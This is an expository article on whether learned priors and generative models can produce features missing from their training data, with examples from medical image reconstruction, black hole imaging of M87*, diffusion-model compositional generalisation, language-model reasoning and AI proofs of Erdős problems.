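One test involved unfamiliar image processing rather than an unfamiliar disease. A network was trained to enlarge low-resolution CT images by a factor of four, using images from six patients that the scanner software had processed with a smooth setting. On another patient's images, sFRC flagged 451 of 12,032 patches with the smooth setting and 787 with a sharp setting absent from the training data. A second network had a higher PSNR with both settings, but sFRC flagged more of its patches, 502 and 901. Some of the increase may be false alarms. The errors included a single loop of bowel that became two, and fat that looked like air, which radiologists treat as a warning sign when it appears in unexpected places.

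Kc and colleagues also examined four of the epilepsy scans that Bhadra and colleagues had used to test a network trained on adult brains. The results show how flagged patches depend on the amount of data and the method:

| Reconstruction method | Data used | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Flagged patches (of 196) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | Nearly all | 30.54 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Half | 29.23 | 0.95 | 22 |
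| Inverse Fourier transform | A third | 27.67 | 0.92 | 60 |
| U-Net trained on adults | A third | 28.18 | 0.93 | 43 |
| Total variation | A third | 28.13 | 0.93 | 42 |

With a third of the data, the U-Net and total variation had almost the same number of flagged patches, although only the U-Net had learned from adult brains. Both had fewer than the plain inverse Fourier transform but many more than the nearly complete scan. In this small test, the missing measurements had a larger effect than the choice between a learned and a hand-designed prior. The researchers reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer and found real errors in most of them, such as a lost sulcus or a missing dark spot.

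However, a flagged patch may not be a hallucination. The inverse Fourier transform uses no learned prior, so its 60 flagged patches largely reflect ordinary artefacts from missing data. The number of flagged patches also depends on the limit. On a CT reconstruction from 36 viewing angles, sFRC flagged nothing at one limit but flagged several regions with a stricter limit and smaller patches. It also missed some visible errors, although in a stack of CT slices it often flagged them in a neighbouring slice. The evidence is also limited because the CT images used to set the limit came from the same patient as the test images.

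sFRC needs a fully sampled reference, so it can help evaluate a method before clinical use but cannot check an accelerated scan that has no reference. It also finds only errors that occur on the test scans. A random set of test patients, like a training set, can lack a rare abnormality by chance, so evaluators have to include such cases in the test set deliberately, even if the training set does not include them.

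## The black hole M87*, where no true image exists to compare

Astronomers have no reference image of M87*, the supermassive black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, because only the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) can image it in such detail. In 2019, the EHT collaboration published the first picture, a blurred bright ring around a dark centre, from observations made in April 2017. Other researchers have since reconstructed the same data with learned priors, some trained on images that contained no black holes. Without a true image, they have to judge a feature by whether the measurements determine it and whether it still appears when the prior changes.

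### A mostly empty Fourier plane

The EHT is a network of radio telescopes that observe the same source at the same time. Each pair of telescopes measures one Fourier component of the image, called a visibility:

V(u, v) = ∫∫ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

I(x, y) is the brightness at each point of the sky. The spatial frequency (u, v) is the separation between two telescopes, as seen from the source, divided by the wavelength of 1.3 mm. The farther apart the telescopes are, the finer the detail they measure. Astronomers call these separations baselines and give them in billions of wavelengths (Gλ). The longest baseline in 2017, between Spain and Hawaii, was 8.2 Gλ, or about 10,700 km, giving a resolution of about 25 microarcseconds (μas). The ring around M87* is about 42 μas across, the apparent size of an orange on the Moon.

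The telescopes stood at only five locations, which gives at most ten widely separated pairs. As the Earth rotates, each pair traces a short arc in the plane of spatial frequencies. *Theoretical Foundation of Black Hole Image Reconstruction using PRIMO* (Psaltis, Özel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gaps between these arcs are at least about 2 Gλ wide. Errors at each telescope also corrupt the phases of the visibilities. Adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes cancels these errors, so researchers often fit the sums, called closure phases. But five locations provide only six independent closure phases at any time.

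### How PRIMO makes an image

PRIMO fills the gaps with a dictionary learned from simulations. In *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*, Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) started from GRMHD simulations, which calculate how hot, magnetised gas moves around a black hole under general relativity. They combined three temperature settings, five gas densities and two kinds of magnetic field, and took 1,024 snapshots from each of the 30 combinations, for a total of 30,720 images.

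They filtered out detail much finer than the EHT can observe and applied principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal patterns and orders them by how much of the variation among the images each accounts for. The first pattern resembles the average image. Adding or subtracting the second makes the ring thicker or thinner, and the next two move brightness from one side to the other. Ten patterns account for 98 per cent of the variation and 20 for 99 per cent.

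A reconstruction is a weighted sum of the first 20 patterns:

I = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a₂₀u₂₀

The Fourier transform is linear, so the visibilities of this image are the same weighted sum of the patterns' visibilities. PRIMO can also scale, rotate and mirror the image. It compares the result with the measured amplitudes and closure phases, and searches for good weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each combination of weights roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with the same mean as in the simulations and twice the standard deviation.

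PRIMO builds every image from all 20 patterns, so the guarantees for sparse combinations of many atoms do not directly apply. It can lose a feature because no weighted sum of the patterns contains it, or because the necessary weights are far from those in the simulations. Adding patterns would let PRIMO represent more features, but Medeiros and colleagues warn that with so few data, several combinations might then fit.

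*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the observations of 11 April 2017 and obtained a ring with a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 μas and a width of 9.6 ± 0.5 μas. The width is at most about 0.23 of the diameter, compared with an earlier upper limit of 0.5. A thinner ring would help astronomers measure the black hole's mass, because the edge of its shadow lies somewhere within the ring.

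The ring's diameter hardly depends on PRIMO. For a very thin ring, the diameter is about 42 × (3.75 / b) μas, where b is the baseline in Gλ at which the visibility amplitude first reaches a minimum. The M87* data have a minimum close to 3.75 Gλ. The ring's width depends on amplitudes beyond about 5 Gλ, where there are few measurements.

For the fitted weights of the first patterns, the posterior is much narrower than the prior, but for later patterns the two have similar widths, so the data add little about those weights. A faint extension below the ring appears only with some numbers of patterns. Medeiros and colleagues say it may be real, since simulations often contain such features, but the data do not require it.

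### Whether PRIMO finds only what it already knew

A method trained on simulated rings might return a ring whatever the telescope observed. Psaltis and colleagues, PRIMO's four developers, answer that the measurements determine more than one would expect from the mostly empty Fourier plane. Their argument relies on the source being compact.

The image can be written as fine structure F multiplied by a window W that falls to zero outside the source. Multiplying two images is equivalent to convolving their Fourier transforms, so each visibility is a weighted average of the transform of F over a neighbourhood in the Fourier plane. The smaller the source, the larger the neighbourhood. Nearby visibilities are correlated because their neighbourhoods overlap, even if F is white noise. In 100 simulated black hole images, the visibilities typically varied over a distance close to the baseline at which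 the amplitude falls to half its central value.

For M87*, this distance is about 2 Gλ. If one draws a circle of that radius around every measurement, the circles cover practically the whole Fourier plane out to about 8 Gλ. The number of independent elements in that region is roughly

π · 8² / (π · 2²) = 16,

which is close to PRIMO's 20 patterns. (Each visibility is a complex number, but opposite points of the plane contain the same information, so this amounts to about 16 ordinary numbers.) The developers conclude that the image depends only marginally on the training set.

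The correlations also extend a little beyond the longest baseline, which gives a limit on the detail that any method can recover without strong assumptions:

θ_min ≳ (1/θ_res + 1/θ_im)⁻¹

Here θ_res is the resolution of the array and θ_im is the size of the source. Baselines of 8 and 2 Gλ correspond to about 26 and 103 μas, so the limit is about 21 μas. Psaltis and colleagues state that anything finer requires information the observations do not contain.

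They also cite tests with mismatched training data. In one, PRIMO learned from simulations of black holes with a spin of 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, and recovered the main features of a simulated image with a spin of 0.7. This test is mild because spin has little effect on the images. The method also worked when the training and test simulations were based on different physical assumptions. In a harder test, Hallur, Medeiros and Lauer (2022) used a training set of red noise (random patterns dominated by broad structures) within a region of finite size. According to Psaltis and colleagues, this training set could also be used to reconstruct black hole images, but only with more components.

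### What compactness leaves open

Correlated visibilities do not determine one another. Suppose the source has a Gaussian outline and white-noise fine structure, and its central amplitude falls to half at a baseline of u₀. The correlation between two visibilities a distance δ apart is then

ρ = 2^(−(δ/u₀)²/2)

A single measurement leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance at the other point unexplained. With u₀ = 2 Gλ, that fraction is 16 per cent at a distance of 1 Gλ and 50 per cent at 2 Gλ. Several measurements around a gap constrain the values inside it better than one does, but points near the edge of a circle can remain quite uncertain.

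The similarity between 16 and 20 does not show that PRIMO has the right 20 patterns either. The original three-pixel dictionary had as many atoms as measurements, yet it fitted the measurements exactly with the wrong signal. Psaltis and colleagues reply that around the ring, PRIMO's patterns vary much like waves of increasing frequency, and that a full series of such waves can represent any variation. PRIMO can therefore plausibly represent many broad shapes absent from the simulations. But it keeps only 20 patterns, so the image will lack any others that the true source needs.

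The red-noise test suggests the same drawback. A broader training set may represent unfamiliar images, but it needs more patterns to do so. If the number of patterns greatly exceeds the 16 or so independent elements, the prior has to determine the remaining weights. With the simulations, a few patterns are enough, provided that the simulations resemble M87*.

Compactness is also an assumption, though the data support it. The amplitudes fall as the baselines lengthen, as expected for a source of limited size. But only the north–south direction has measurements near 2 Gλ, and the developers infer a similar scale in other directions because the data are generally similar. Telescopes close together also received more light than astronomers expect from the compact source. Following earlier EHT work, Medeiros and colleagues attribute the excess to extended emission, which they leave out of the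 image. They set the brightness of the compact source to 0.6 jansky, a unit of radio brightness, and found the same main features with 0.5 and 0.7. If the imaged source were twice as wide, the correlations would extend over only 1 Gλ, and the same region would contain 64 independent elements instead of 16.

Detail finer than the resolution limit depends most on the simulations. Each pattern combines broad and fine structure as they occur together in the simulations. The data determine a pattern's weight through its broad structure, and the fine structure is then added with the same weight. Medeiros and colleagues present this superresolution as an advantage, which it is if the simulations are right. If M87* combined familiar broad structure with unfamiliar fine structure, PRIMO would still add the familiar fine structure.

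The reported width of 9.6 μas is less than half the limit of 21 μas, but the long baselines can still distinguish a thin ring from a thick one if the ring is roughly Gaussian in profile. At 8 Gλ, a thin ring blurred by a Gaussian 10 μas wide keeps about 59 per cent of its visibility amplitude, while one blurred by 20 μas keeps about 12 per cent. Clumps of gas also change those amplitudes, though, and PRIMO's assumptions about clumps come from the simulations. The stated error of 0.5 μas does not account for the possibility that the simulations are wrong.

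### The same data with four learned priors

One way to test for that possibility is to replace the simulations. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, trained four diffusion priors and used the same reconstruction method with each:

- **CIFAR-10**, 45,000 photographs of animals and everyday objects such as cars.
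- **GRMHD**, 100,000 simulated images from the same broad class of physics that PRIMO uses.
- **RIAF**, 9,070 images from a simpler model of gas around a black hole, in which the source is a smooth crescent.
- **CelebA**, 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces.

For each prior, they fitted a second network to generate images that fit the data and were probable under the prior. The data were closure phases and closure amplitudes. A closure amplitude combines measurements from four telescopes so that errors in the telescopes' sensitivity cancel.

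The researchers first tested the priors on simulated observations of known sources, one of which was a pair of separate blobs. For that source, reconstructions with the CIFAR-10 prior had an average correlation of 0.94 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.49 with the GRMHD prior, which tends to put a thin ring at the centre of any image. Yet both fitted the data well, with closure-phase misfits of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for GRMHD, where about 1 is a good fit. The correlation also varied little across the GRMHD samples, with a standard deviation of 0.03. An astronomer could not have told from the data fit or the posterior spread that the GRMHD image was wrong.

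A ring reconstructed with a GRMHD prior is therefore weak evidence for a ring in the sky. Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that earlier evidence is needed, and justify training on simulated black holes by noting that general-purpose methods had already found a ring.

On the real M87* data, all four priors produced a ring-like structure on each of the four observing days. The table shows where the images for 11 April, the day PRIMO also used, agreed and where they differed. The last column gives the brightness inside the ring relative to that of the ring, and the last row comes from an earlier EHT method with a hand-designed prior.

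| Prior | Diameter (μas) | Width (μas) | Central brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.5 ± 5.3 | 12.4 ± 3.0 | 0.07 |
| GRMHD | 42.4 ± 2.7 | 9.3 ± 4.0 | 0.02 |
| RIAF | 45.0 ± 2.2 | 18.5 ± 3.1 | 0.23 |
| CelebA | 44.2 ± 5.2 | 13.1 ± 4.0 | 0.08 |
| Hand-designed | 41.1 ± 1.2 | 15.6 ± 0.9 | 0.04 |

The diameters agree to within their errors. The priors also gave similar results for the direction of the ring's brightest part and how much brighter it is. The widths differ by a factor of two and the central brightness by a factor of more than ten. A patch of light southwest of the ring appeared at different strengths with three of the priors, but not with RIAF. Feng and colleagues therefore treat it as dependent on the prior.

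Agreement was weaker on 10 April, the day with the fewest observations. For that day, the CelebA prior gave a diameter of 55.0 ± 15.8 μas, while the other learned priors gave diameters between 41 and 44 μas.

### What agreement between priors is worth

The most informative results come from the priors trained on images without black holes. The GRMHD training images had rings between 35 and 48 μas across, so a diameter of 42 μas from that prior partly reflects the choice of training images. The CIFAR-10 and CelebA priors had no such rings in their training data, yet both led to a ring of about the right size. This is strong evidence that the measurements determine the ring, and it shows that a learned prior can return an object absent from its training data. The parts of the object were less new, since the ring resembles an eye in the CelebA reconstructions and CIFAR-10 contains small smooth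 patches that can form many shapes.

The priors still share several assumptions. They all describe a compact, centred source in a field 128 μas wide, and the reconstructions use the same observations and algorithm. If four priors each had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a false ring, all four would produce one in only 1 case in 10,000. If the false ring came from a shared assumption, all four could produce it in 1 case in 10. Agreement is even less informative about what is missing from the images, such as light from far outside the field, which cannot appear in any of them.

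Disagreement is easier to interpret, because when several images fit the same data about equally well but have different widths, the data do not determine the width. RIAF fitted M87* somewhat worse than the other priors, and Feng and colleagues consider it too restrictive for this source. But even without RIAF, the widths from the learned priors range from 9.3 to 13.1 μas. This range is uncertain because the GRMHD images had pixels half as wide as the rest.

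The GRMHD width of 9.3 μas is very close to PRIMO's 9.6 μas, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both priors came from similar simulations. The comparison does not refute PRIMO's value either, since PRIMO used the visibility amplitudes themselves, which constrain the image more than closure amplitudes do but require assumptions about the telescopes' calibration. A fairer test would fit the same data as PRIMO with a prior that has not learned ring thickness from GRMHD simulations.

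### Trust where independent checks exist

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that such independent tests matter more than understanding how a learned method works. One of their examples is a network that searched Hubble Space Telescope images for asteroid trails. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. The experts could assess the network's reliability without knowing how it reached its decisions, because they could look at the trails themselves.

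For black hole imaging, they propose that the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and that researchers track the biases their choices introduce. A method can then be useful for sources and resolutions that other methods have already explored, where known results provide a benchmark. Beyond those sources and resolutions, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

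PRIMO is fairly transparent, since it adds up 20 known patterns. Doboszewski and Elder are more concerned about the GRMHD simulations those patterns come from. For M87*, a clear class of simulations reproduces the observations. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, no single simulation satisfies all 11 observational constraints that the EHT collaboration applied, and the collaboration cannot tell which assumption is at fault. A prior trained on those simulations may well exclude the true source. Doboszewski and Elder also describe a cosmology network that estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy, but failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations.

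It is also doubtful that PRIMO counts as an independent check on the 2019 image. Doboszewski and Elder point out that its simulations assume a black hole mass based partly on that image, and that both reconstructions use the 2017 data. The assumed mass does not fix the ring's diameter, however, because PRIMO can rescale its patterns to allow rings from roughly 10 to 60 μas across. The ring shape depends more on the simulations than the diameter does, because nearly all the training images share that shape.

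They conclude that PRIMO's superresolved detail is not reliable at present, because no independent method can check it. They think it could still be useful as a prediction about future observations. The EHT plans to observe at 345 GHz instead of 230 GHz, which would extend its longest baseline from 8.2 to about 12.3 Gλ. PRIMO's image already implies particular visibilities in that range, although the gas may look somewhat different at the higher frequency.

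## Image and language models tested on cases left out of training

Several groups have trained image and language models on artificial data with certain cases removed, then requested the missing cases, much as biologists test protein models on folds withheld from training. These researchers know what is missing because they removed it, whereas nobody can say exactly what PRIMO's simulations lack without knowing what M87* really looks like. The image and language tests involve no measurements of a hidden signal, so the result depends only on the request and on what the model can produce.

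### Why a perfect fit would only copy

A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly could only reproduce it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. For training images x₁, …, x_N, the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image x is a weighted average:

x̂(x) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

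Each weight is the probability that x started out as training image i. Suppose the squared distance from x to one of the scaled training images is 1, and to another it is 2. The nearer image is only 1.6 times as likely as the other when the noise variance is 1, but e⁵⁰ times as likely when the variance is 0.01. So as the model removes noise, its guess converges to a single training image. A prior like this assigns zero probability to everything except the training images, so no measurement could make it return a feature absent from them.

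Any originality must therefore come from an imperfect fit. Kamb and Ganguli trace it to the structure of convolutional networks, a common design for image models. These networks compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood and treat all positions in much the same way. The best denoiser under these two constraints still takes a weighted average, but it compares only the patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in the training images. Distant parts of a generated image can then match patches from different training images, producing a mosaic.

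The researchers prove that every pixel of a finished mosaic equals the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. Their simplest example has a training set of one black and one white image, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel must have the majority colour of the patch around it. A black stripe two pixels wide is possible on a white background, because 6 of the 9 pixels around each black pixel are black. A stripe one pixel wide is impossible, because only 3 of the 9 would be black. A grey pixel is also impossible. The theory therefore allows a huge number of new arrangements, but no new pixel values and no small details unlike anything in the training patches.

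Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by setting their formula's patch size at each noise level to match trained networks, then giving the formula and the networks the same starting noise. Across four image collections, the formula typically explained about 89 to 96 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. It also reproduced some of their mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

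The theory fits less well when a network also contains attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such network, its formula explained about 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 48 per cent for the formula for pure copying. Many current image models use attention, so patch recombination only partly explains what they can produce.

Larger models also operate outside the region their training covered for much of the generation process. In training, noisy versions of an image with d pixel values lie about σ√d from the scaled original, where σ is the noise level. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) tracked a model trained on everyday photographs and found that the partly denoised images soon lay farther than this from the training images. The network has to extrapolate there, so the result depends on the network's structure as well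 as its training examples.

### From memorising to generalising

How much a network copies its training images depends on how many there are. For *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of denoising networks on sets of 1 to 100,000 photographs of faces. The two sets in each pair had no photographs in common, and both networks generated an image from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs, each network nearly copied images from its own set. With 1,000, the results looked like distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the images in either set.

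The agreement between the two networks, each trained on a different set of photographs, is strong evidence that they learned about faces in general and not just about particular photographs. But both sets came from the same collection, so if it lacks some feature, the networks can agree on a distribution that lacks it too. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation by this agreement and acknowledge that it does not measure how far the shared distribution is from the true one.

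Some of the networks' similarities come from their structure. Near any given image, the denoiser behaves as if it split the image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and then shrank each pattern separately. For a pattern with strength a, the ideal factor is a² / (a² + σ²), which has the same form as the estimate in the three-pixel example. Weak patterns therefore mostly disappear along with the noise. When the researchers trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, the networks still partly used the wave-like ones. This built-in bias toward contours and smooth regions may help explain why a prior trained on brains can also reconstruct knees.

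### Combinations missing from training

New combinations of familiar attributes are easier to study with simple drawings. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used pictures of a single object that could be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set contained large red circles and three other combinations that each changed one attribute, leaving four of the eight combinations for testing. The small blue triangle differed from every training combination in at least two attributes, while each of the other three test combinations differed from its nearest training combination in only one attribute.

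The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but it drew mostly red objects until about the tenth. It began to colour the nearer withheld combinations correctly around the twentieth pass and the small blue triangle around the fortieth. The final improvement looked sudden because the researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct. Raising each probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.125 to 0.73.

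A model could fail on a new combination even when it had seen every part in training. In another design, the only small shapes in the training data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct this. The three-pixel dictionary failed similarly, because two pixels that always occurred together became a single atom.

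A model may also be able to produce a combination that ordinary requests don't elicit. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and tested it by requesting small blue circles. Early in training, the model returned something close to one of the three kinds it was trained on. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost every time, while others still failed. Yet all five could produce them after about 6,000 steps if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request or adjusted the network's internal activations.

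In a test with photographs, the model was trained without images of women with hats. Even after two million training steps, it never learned to respond correctly to requests for them, but adjusting its activations did produce such images. A failed request is therefore weak evidence that a prior cannot express a feature, because the model may still be able to produce it in another way. This resembles optimisation error in reconstruction, where a search misses an answer that the prior allows.

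Incomplete labels can also make a model link separate attributes. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles, then requested blue triangles, which were not in the training data. As they removed the word from more labels, the generated triangles changed from blue to purple to red. They suggest that the same problem explains why a commercial model drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

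Training sets with many different combinations of attributes seem to be the most useful. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. More images of the same combinations do little to show which attributes can vary separately.

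### Values missing from training

Withholding an attribute value is a harder test. In one experiment by Okawa and colleagues, any blue objects in the training data were large circles. The model needed about ten of them before it could change the colour of other objects. Learning to change shapes took more examples, and the ability appeared only above a threshold. Below these thresholds, the model had too little information about the new value to combine it with other attributes.

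Numerical attributes give a model more opportunity to extrapolate, because it might infer a rule that links one value to the next. Sethi and colleagues tested this with 64-by-64-pixel drawings and gave the model each requested value as a number. They trained models on a limited range of each attribute and requested values outside that range. The table shows the average accuracy of their standard design.

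| Attribute | Values in training | Values outside training | Accuracy in training range | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 51.5% |
| Position, horizontal and vertical | Up to 18 pixels from the centre | At least 4 pixels beyond this square | 100% | 29.7% |
| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° | 100% | 68.0% |
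| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100% | 52.5% |

Performance declined quickly, which these averages do not show. All three runs could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, but none could reliably draw one of 27 pixels or more. For positions far outside the training square, the model sometimes drew several circles instead of one. Increasing the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 made no clear difference, because the extra images came from the same range.

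However, the models did more than copy the nearest training value. At every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, the output was closer to the requested radius than the nearest training radius was. For rotation, four of ten runs had an average error below 2° across the missing angles, while three had errors above 30° near 0°, the angle farthest from the training data. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the training data alone did not determine how the network would extrapolate.

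The way the researchers encoded the request also affected accuracy. A simple linear encoding gave 51.5 per cent accuracy for unfamiliar sizes, while two common alternatives gave 7.1 and 9.9 per cent. For rotation, the standard design used the sine and cosine of the angle, so 359° and 1° had similar encodings. This gave the network information about angles that the examples lacked.

The right structure can also help a model draw more objects than its training images contain. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) found that models succeeded at this only when each part of the image depended mainly on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. When Bradley built this property into one of the failing models, it succeeded too, which suggests that the property was a cause of success.

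### What a compositional guarantee requires

A theorem by Wiedemer and colleagues makes the role of structure precise. It concerns images, or other outputs, of the form

f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Here z₁ might describe one shape and z₂ another. Each function φ draws a single shape, and C overlays the drawings. A model that fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on new combinations if, besides some technical smoothness requirements, three conditions hold:

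- The model uses the correct rule C and has a separate component for each factor.
- The training data include every value of each factor that will occur in the test, though not every combination.
- For each value of a factor, the training images together reveal every aspect of that component's output. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to that output, stacked over the relevant training images, form a matrix of full column rank.

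The rank condition is like the requirement that a feature must not lie in the null space, but it applies to the training data instead of the measurements. If one shape always covers the left half of another in the training images, changing the hidden half would not change any of those images. Two models could therefore fit the data perfectly but differ in the hidden half, and their predictions would differ for a new combination in which that half is visible.

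This condition can be hard to check for real data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) relates its method to the theorem but offers no guarantee, because it cannot show that its data-generating process meets the rank condition. The theorem also doesn't cover new values of a factor, such as a larger radius. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews results that do cover such cases, for example by assuming that an intervention has a linear effect. Training examples alone cannot establish that the effect stays linear outside their range.

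Even a known rule for combining parts can fail if the model learned the parts inaccurately. A toy test in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) combines two distributions, one wide horizontally and the other wide vertically. The result is a round cloud that extends into areas where each original distribution has little data. In one setting, exact scores reproduced the cloud almost perfectly but learned scores did not, and training on 10,000 samples worked hardly better than training on 100. Guarantees for diffusion priors also depend on accurately learned scores.

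### Language models beyond their training

Outsiders usually can't inspect a large language model's training data, so they rarely know whether a test case was left out of it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models from scratch in an artificial environment. It then varies the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. The models' chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write before an answer, broke down on tests outside the training distribution.

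The paper concludes that such reasoning approximates patterns seen in training. That is a fair reading of these controlled tests, but an artificial environment gives a model few parts to recombine, so the result does not show where the limit is for models trained on a large share of the world's text.

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning lets a model reach solutions that the base model, the version before this training, could not. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that pass an automatic check more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained and base models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when k was large.

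Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 1 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, but about 92 per cent with 256. A trained model that always solves 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70 per cent with either number of attempts. The trained model is far more useful for most purposes, but it solves fewer problems when both models get 256 attempts.

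The paper also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. It concludes that the base model limits what this form of training can achieve, whereas distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can add new patterns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

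The order of the training problems could matter. Suppose a solution requires three independent steps, and the base model gets each right once in 100 attempts. It then finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so training on the full problem has almost no correct solutions to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model finds the whole solution in about 73 per cent of attempts.

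Whether the base model could reach this solution depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model typically gives every sequence of words some probability, so there may be no strict boundary between the solutions it can reach and those it can't. The same issue arises with diffusion priors.

### Open problems solved in 2026

The solution to an unsolved mathematical problem is absent from the training data without anyone having to remove it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In the official run, each model had one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models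 resolved none.

Astra resolved five problems in total when Epoch AI made further attempts, often with larger budgets. By 29 October, 17 had been resolved by anyone, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The total of 17 can't be compared with the success rate in the official run, because the attempts did not follow the same rules.

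If a model solves a problem that was truly open, it can't have copied a complete solution from its training data. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about.

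The repeated attempts provide some further evidence against copying. One conjecture concerns the primes that divide sums of two different members of a set of n natural numbers. Astra proved in four separate attempts that the number of such primes grows faster than log n. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found three distinct arguments among the four proofs, giving lower bounds that grow as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2).

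Establishing whether the parts of a solution were new is much harder. An example is Astra's proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points.

For every ordering of the n points, the proof counts the later points that share an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orderings is 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, if some tree with k points is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which contradicts the assumption about the number of edges.

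As with the three-pixel signal, whether the proof contains a new part depends on how one describes it. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique in combinatorics, so one could call the proof a new use of a familiar part. One could also call the choice of what to count a new part. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't settle the question, because every proof the benchmark accepts uses the same three axioms and the same rules of inference. At that level, even a highly original proof contains only familiar parts.

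Adamczewski and Bloom likewise warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. They expect experts to need time to judge how much of a solution is new. Even if experts agreed on which parts of a proof were important, outsiders could not search the training data for those parts.

A new combination can still be valuable. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

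These successes also do not resolve the dispute about reinforcement learning. Astra could keep trying until Lean accepted a proof or the budget ran out, so it may have found solutions that it would rarely produce in a single try. Epoch AI did not report tests of the corresponding base model, which might also have found some of these solutions with enough attempts.

The failures are just as hard to interpret, because a model may find the right argument but reach its spending limit before writing it in Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

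## Protein structure models and unseen folds

Protein structure prediction involves measurements of a hidden signal, unlike the tests on image and language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 model predicts this shape from the protein's sequence and an alignment, a table that lines up the sequence with those of related proteins. The shape is the hidden signal, the alignment provides evidence about it, and the trained network fills in what the alignment leaves undetermined.

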